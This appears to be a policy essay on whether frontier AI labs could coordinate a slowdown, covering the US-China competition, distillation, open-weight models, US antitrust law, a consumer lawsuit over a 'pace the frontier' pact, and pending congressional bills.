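Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, thinks the lead is small and overrated. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and he expects any lead in software to be shorter still. Chinese models sell for about a tenth of the price of American ones, and he argues that countries gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model. Wu (2026) similarly argues in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?* that cheap models that are good enough cut into profits by reducing what companies can charge for the best ones.

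Under Amodei's rule, a two-month lead allows two months of delay, so a small lead is not in itself a reason to slow down. Graylin's case for restraint depends on his other claim, that being ahead brings little lasting advantage. That may be true of chatbots, but it is much less clear for a model that can build its own successors, because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

Bauschard raises a different problem with lengthening the lead, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed US companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. A letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), adds that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". In Roussel and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes the leader more willing to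 pause but the follower less willing. Export controls could make it easier for US labs to slow down alone but harder to get China to join them.

### What China has done about limits

Chinese companies have shown little interest in slowing down together. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China shared the American labs' second thoughts. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had already announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 at a conference in Shanghai in July, six weeks after Anthropic called for a global way to pause.

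The Chinese government restricts its AI companies, though it does not seem to be trying to slow frontier development for safety reasons. According to Graylin, officials review models before their public release, and companies need permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips even though the United States now allows the sales. Remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by the spring. The government has also pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. These measures slow the labs and suggest that Beijing could enforce a limit on its own companies if it wanted one.

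The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps the White House took around a Chinese state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and incident reports might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. But neither government would learn from the hotline how fast the other was developing AI.

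### Copying and open release

A developer can catch up cheaply by distillation, asking a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. In July Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by doing this without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). US agencies have since accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts also credit the companies' efficiency (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Graylin doubts that copying explains most of the progress, because labs everywhere distil each other's models and researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. However, a country can have excellent researchers and also copy, and the paper count doesn't show how much each contributed.

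Distillation helps a follower catch up more than it helps it overtake, because once it has caught up, it has no stronger models to copy. If US labs stopped at a cap, Chinese labs could use distillation to approach it but would have to pass it largely alone. Limits on releases would therefore be more useful than they first appear, because they leave rivals with older models to copy. Theft is a greater threat. Parrack points out that a country that stole a model could erase much of the lead overnight, and argues that US labs should use the time gained by pacing to improve their security.

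When a company releases a model openly, it shortens the leader's lead over every rival at once. The American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model by adapting one of Moonshot's, and any start-up can begin the same way. According to Graylin, Chinese companies publish models mainly for commercial reasons. Alibaba wants to sell cloud services, DeepSeek wants to attract researchers, and MiniMax wants developers to build on its products. Alibaba is already debating whether openness costs it too much revenue, so the practice may not last, though companies can't take back models that people have already downloaded.

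Open-weight models can be dangerous even if they never reach the frontier. Researchers at Epoch AI had one, GLM 5.3, attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users, and it built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fudenberg and Koh's models leave out this harm because, in them, danger depends only on the most advanced lab. If the leading labs were capped and open-weight developers kept their current pace, defenders would have only about half a year before anyone could download a model at the cap, possibly with its safeguards removed.

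Cheap open models would also take customers from labs that had slowed down. Cartels broke up more often when a member could not cover its interest payments, so losing customers could strain an agreement that included OpenAI well before a Chinese lab overtook the company.

### New companies

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese competitors. If 20 companies outside an agreement each had a 5% chance of reaching the frontier in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64% within a year and 87% within two. Negotiators might not know whom to invite. Graylin says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025.

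A slowdown makes entry more attractive, much as a cartel's high prices do, because it gives newcomers more time to catch up with the frontier. In Gan's calibrated model, each added lab increases the total danger. The incumbents could respond by speeding up again, which would end the slowdown, or by buying the newcomer, which would encourage others to enter.

The main obstacle for newcomers is getting enough computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive small amounts of computing power outside it, since the most powerful models need far more. They add that most goals would still require some assurance that all relevant developers were complying.

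That obstacle shrinks every year if the limit stays where it is. At the rate of improvement that Patel and Han found, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $150 million in three years. Many more companies could then afford to pass the limit. The owners of large data centres could refuse to rent to developers that ignored the limit, which would stop most start-ups, but a Chinese company with its own chips would not need to rent.

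## Competition law and limits set by statute

Data centre owners who jointly refused to serve such a company could break American competition law, and so could the labs that agreed on the limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains someone, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the law as covering only unreasonable restraints.

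Courts judge whether an agreement is unreasonable in two ways. The first is to treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, or illegal per se, usually those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. The companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that they meant well or that its terms were reasonable. Lawyers call it a naked restraint, because the companies do nothing together except compete less.

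Judges assess most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit.

An agreement to develop AI more slowly resembles a limit on output, but it restricts how fast a product improves rather than how much of it companies sell. There is little case law on such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, but they settled before trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned technology that would have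 helped the public, whereas AI labs would be delaying technology they consider dangerous.

That difference may not help the labs much in an American court. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. A defendant can argue that a restriction makes competition work better, but not that competition is harmful, and the case for pacing is close to the second argument. A lab could answer that a disaster would end the market altogether, so restraint protects competition in the long run. A judge would then have to estimate the chance of disaster, on which the labs' leaders disagree.

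### Standards, speed limits and mergers

Shared safety standards are the easiest case. Competitors in many industries write standards together, and judges normally apply the rule of reason to such agreements. Labs could probably agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, or on what access evaluators should get. Their legal position would be weaker if they chose a standard to shut out a competitor. In 1980 steel producers packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code, and the Supreme Court later held that competition law applied to the producers. A standard that no open-weight model could meet might lead to a similar lawsuit.

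A common speed limit is much riskier. If labs agreed to spend at most 15% of their computing power on capability research, each would be promising its rivals to improve its products more slowly. A plaintiff would call that a naked restraint. Courts hesitate to condemn a new kind of agreement automatically, so they might apply the rule of reason, but the labs would still need a defence that the 1978 decision allows. A privately agreed capability cap has the same problem. The cap that Altman and Brockman proposed gives the government no role, so it carries more legal risk than the federal speed limits Amodei asked for.

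Checking for breaches of a slowdown agreement could add to the legal risk. Most of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample exchanged sales or production figures, and plaintiffs use such exchanges as evidence of a conspiracy. Labs that swapped detailed compute records would create similar evidence. An evaluator who reported only whether each lab was within the limit would reveal less, though the labs would still have agreed to the limit.

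Labs can also slow down without an agreement. A company may watch and respond to its rivals, as long as it decides alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of reversible slowdowns, each lab sets its speed based on both labs' positions, which requires no promise. If independent evaluators published those positions, two labs could in principle pace each other legally. But a lab that publicly offered to slow down if its rival did would take a legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for proposing on a call with investors to end a price war, although its rival had not accepted.

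A merger removes the need for an agreement between labs, because a single company can develop as slowly as it likes. But the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Under their 2023 guidelines, the Justice Department and FTC measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. They presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800. If four labs each had 25% of the market, a merger of two would raise the total from 2,500 to 3,750, which meets both conditions.

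Safety would be a weak defence here too, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that wider social benefits cannot justify a merger that substantially lessens competition. Regulators can make an exception for a company that is about to fail and has no other buyer that would harm competition less. That might help OpenAI if it had nearly run out of money and could not raise more. The two labs would also have to keep competing until the deal closed, so they could not pause together during the merger review, which could take as long as the one for Sirius and XM. If labs instead jointly paid a rival to stop, as the Irish beef processors planned to do, an American court might well treat the deal as a naked restraint.

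### The lawsuit against four AI companies

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Musk's SpaceX) in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses).

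The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies that day as acceptance. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the waiver request proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's answer proves they meant to go ahead anyway.

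The plaintiffs also cite the July petition by lab employees, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour alone is not enough. Lehane's statement helps them, though the companies may have been discussing how to test models. Four executives who say a slowdown would be good have not necessarily agreed to one. Harm may be even harder to prove, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the lawsuit began and Anthropic seems to have decided on its own to postpone its next model. There was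 no public report of a ruling by early December.

Even if the companies lost an antitrust suit, the damages might be small relative to their revenue. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 30 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the damages would be $720 million, or about $2.2 billion after tripling. That is less than two weeks of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. An injunction would matter more, because it could forbid the talks that labs need to reassure each other. Executives who take part in a cartel can also go to prison for up to ten years, but a criminal case over a publicly announced safety agreement seems unlikely.

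### Do the labs need an exemption?

Amodei asked for permission to hold certain conversations, but some companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Earlier in 2026, senators had sought to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No exemption was in force when the subscribers sued.

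The administration's answer was hostile. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a profitable company from competitors, so "moat-digging" means that the labs want such protection. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had made a similar point on 15 September, in what he called his personal opinion. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Critics outside the government agree with him. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

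Altman's view that safety work can start without an exemption has considerable legal support. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room to work together than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned a group of competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them oppose a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubts that the 1978 engineers' decision allows regulators to weigh safety against competition. The Chamber chose the experts and does not name them beside their answers, so the answers can't establish how widely the profession shares these views.

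The main existing routes protect labs that work together on safety better than labs that agree to do less research:

| Route | What it offers | Main weakness for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency says whether it would challenge a plan | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Registered joint research venture | The rule of reason, and no tripling of damages | Does not generally cover promises to limit other research |
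| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence against competition claims | The government has to sponsor and supervise it |
| Joint lobbying for a law | Broad protection from competition claims | Covers asking for a limit, not observing one privately |

The case for an antitrust exemption is weak for standards and evaluators but much stronger for a shared speed limit, because a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. The Defense Production Act could in principle protect a slowdown, but only with the help of an administration that has so far opposed one.

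An exemption from competition law would allow labs to agree to slow down, but it would not enforce the agreement. Finland's legal cartels suggest that legal permission alone might be enough for some agreements. An exemption would help most in a stag hunt, where each lab prefers to slow down if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would still gain by cheating.

### How a statute changes the game

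A statutory limit avoids most of the competition-law problem, because labs can obey a law without making an agreement with their rivals. Congress set such a limit for cigarette companies when it banned their broadcast advertisements. A statute also binds labs that would have refused to sign a pact, as well as labs founded later. And it should reduce the exit loss, because investors have less reason to abandon a lab for slowing down if its American competitors must slow down too.

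The reward for cheating changes most. In Gan's model, a lab that breaks the common rule while the others comply gains about 0.6 times the value of its business without the prize. A fine deters cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than that gain. If inspectors catch 80% of breaches, the fine has to be more than 75% of that value. If they catch half, it has to be more than 120%, which a lab that cheated and still lost the prize could not pay.

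Legislators rarely set fines that large. The power to stop a training run would work better, because a lab that is stopped in time gains almost nothing from having started. But officials would have to know about the run while it was under way, so the law would have to require embedded evaluators or frequent compute reports, as well as set penalties.

A statute can also fail. It does not bind Chinese labs, and a later Congress can repeal it. An administration that dislikes it can decline to enforce it, and labs would then have to guess again what their competitors will do.

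### The bills before Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what else they would require:

| Proposal | Main features | Direct limit on the speed of development? |
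|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Yes, if the government chooses to set one |

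Approval rules would reduce the reward for racing, since an unsold model earns nothing directly, but a lab could still use that model to build the next one. Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is also the least advanced of the three, because it is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. In Gan's scenario, the racing labs get through the whole takeoff period in 18 months. Labs that expected a limit might also rush to finish their most ambitious training runs before it applied. Congress could reduce both problems by introducing compute reporting and a temporary limit first, and the full system later.

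The draft would also leave the decision to the government, and the present administration might never use the power. Officials would need a measure of capability growth that labs could not easily manipulate, and neither perplexity nor benchmarks yet provide one.

Federal proposals moved away from overriding state AI laws during the year. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state rules for three years. A September draft from Senate negotiators combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, so California or New York could still go further.

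### Would such limits protect the incumbents?

Ferguson's objection is partly right. If complying with a law cost $50 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $500 million would spend a tenth of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate, would spend less than a thousandth. Congress could exempt developers well behind the frontier, but a common speed limit would still preserve the order of the labs near the front. Letting followers catch up at full speed would avoid this, but it would put more labs at the frontier, which increases the danger in Gan's model. A slowdown may therefore require accepting some protection for incumbents.

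The objection also applies more strongly to an exemption than to a statute, because an exemption would let the leading labs choose the limit themselves, and they could set it where it hurt their competitors most. A public agency would choose a statutory limit, and companies that disagreed could challenge it in court.

Companies would still try to influence the law, but not necessarily to make it stricter. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might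 make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. Anthropic said it would revise the text after safety advocates protested, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic's draft set a high bar for government action against any lab, including Anthropic. A company trying to shut out smaller rivals would probably have asked for rules that they could not meet. If labs typically lobby this way in private, a limit passed by Congress is more likely to be too loose to slow the leaders than so strict that nobody can challenge them.
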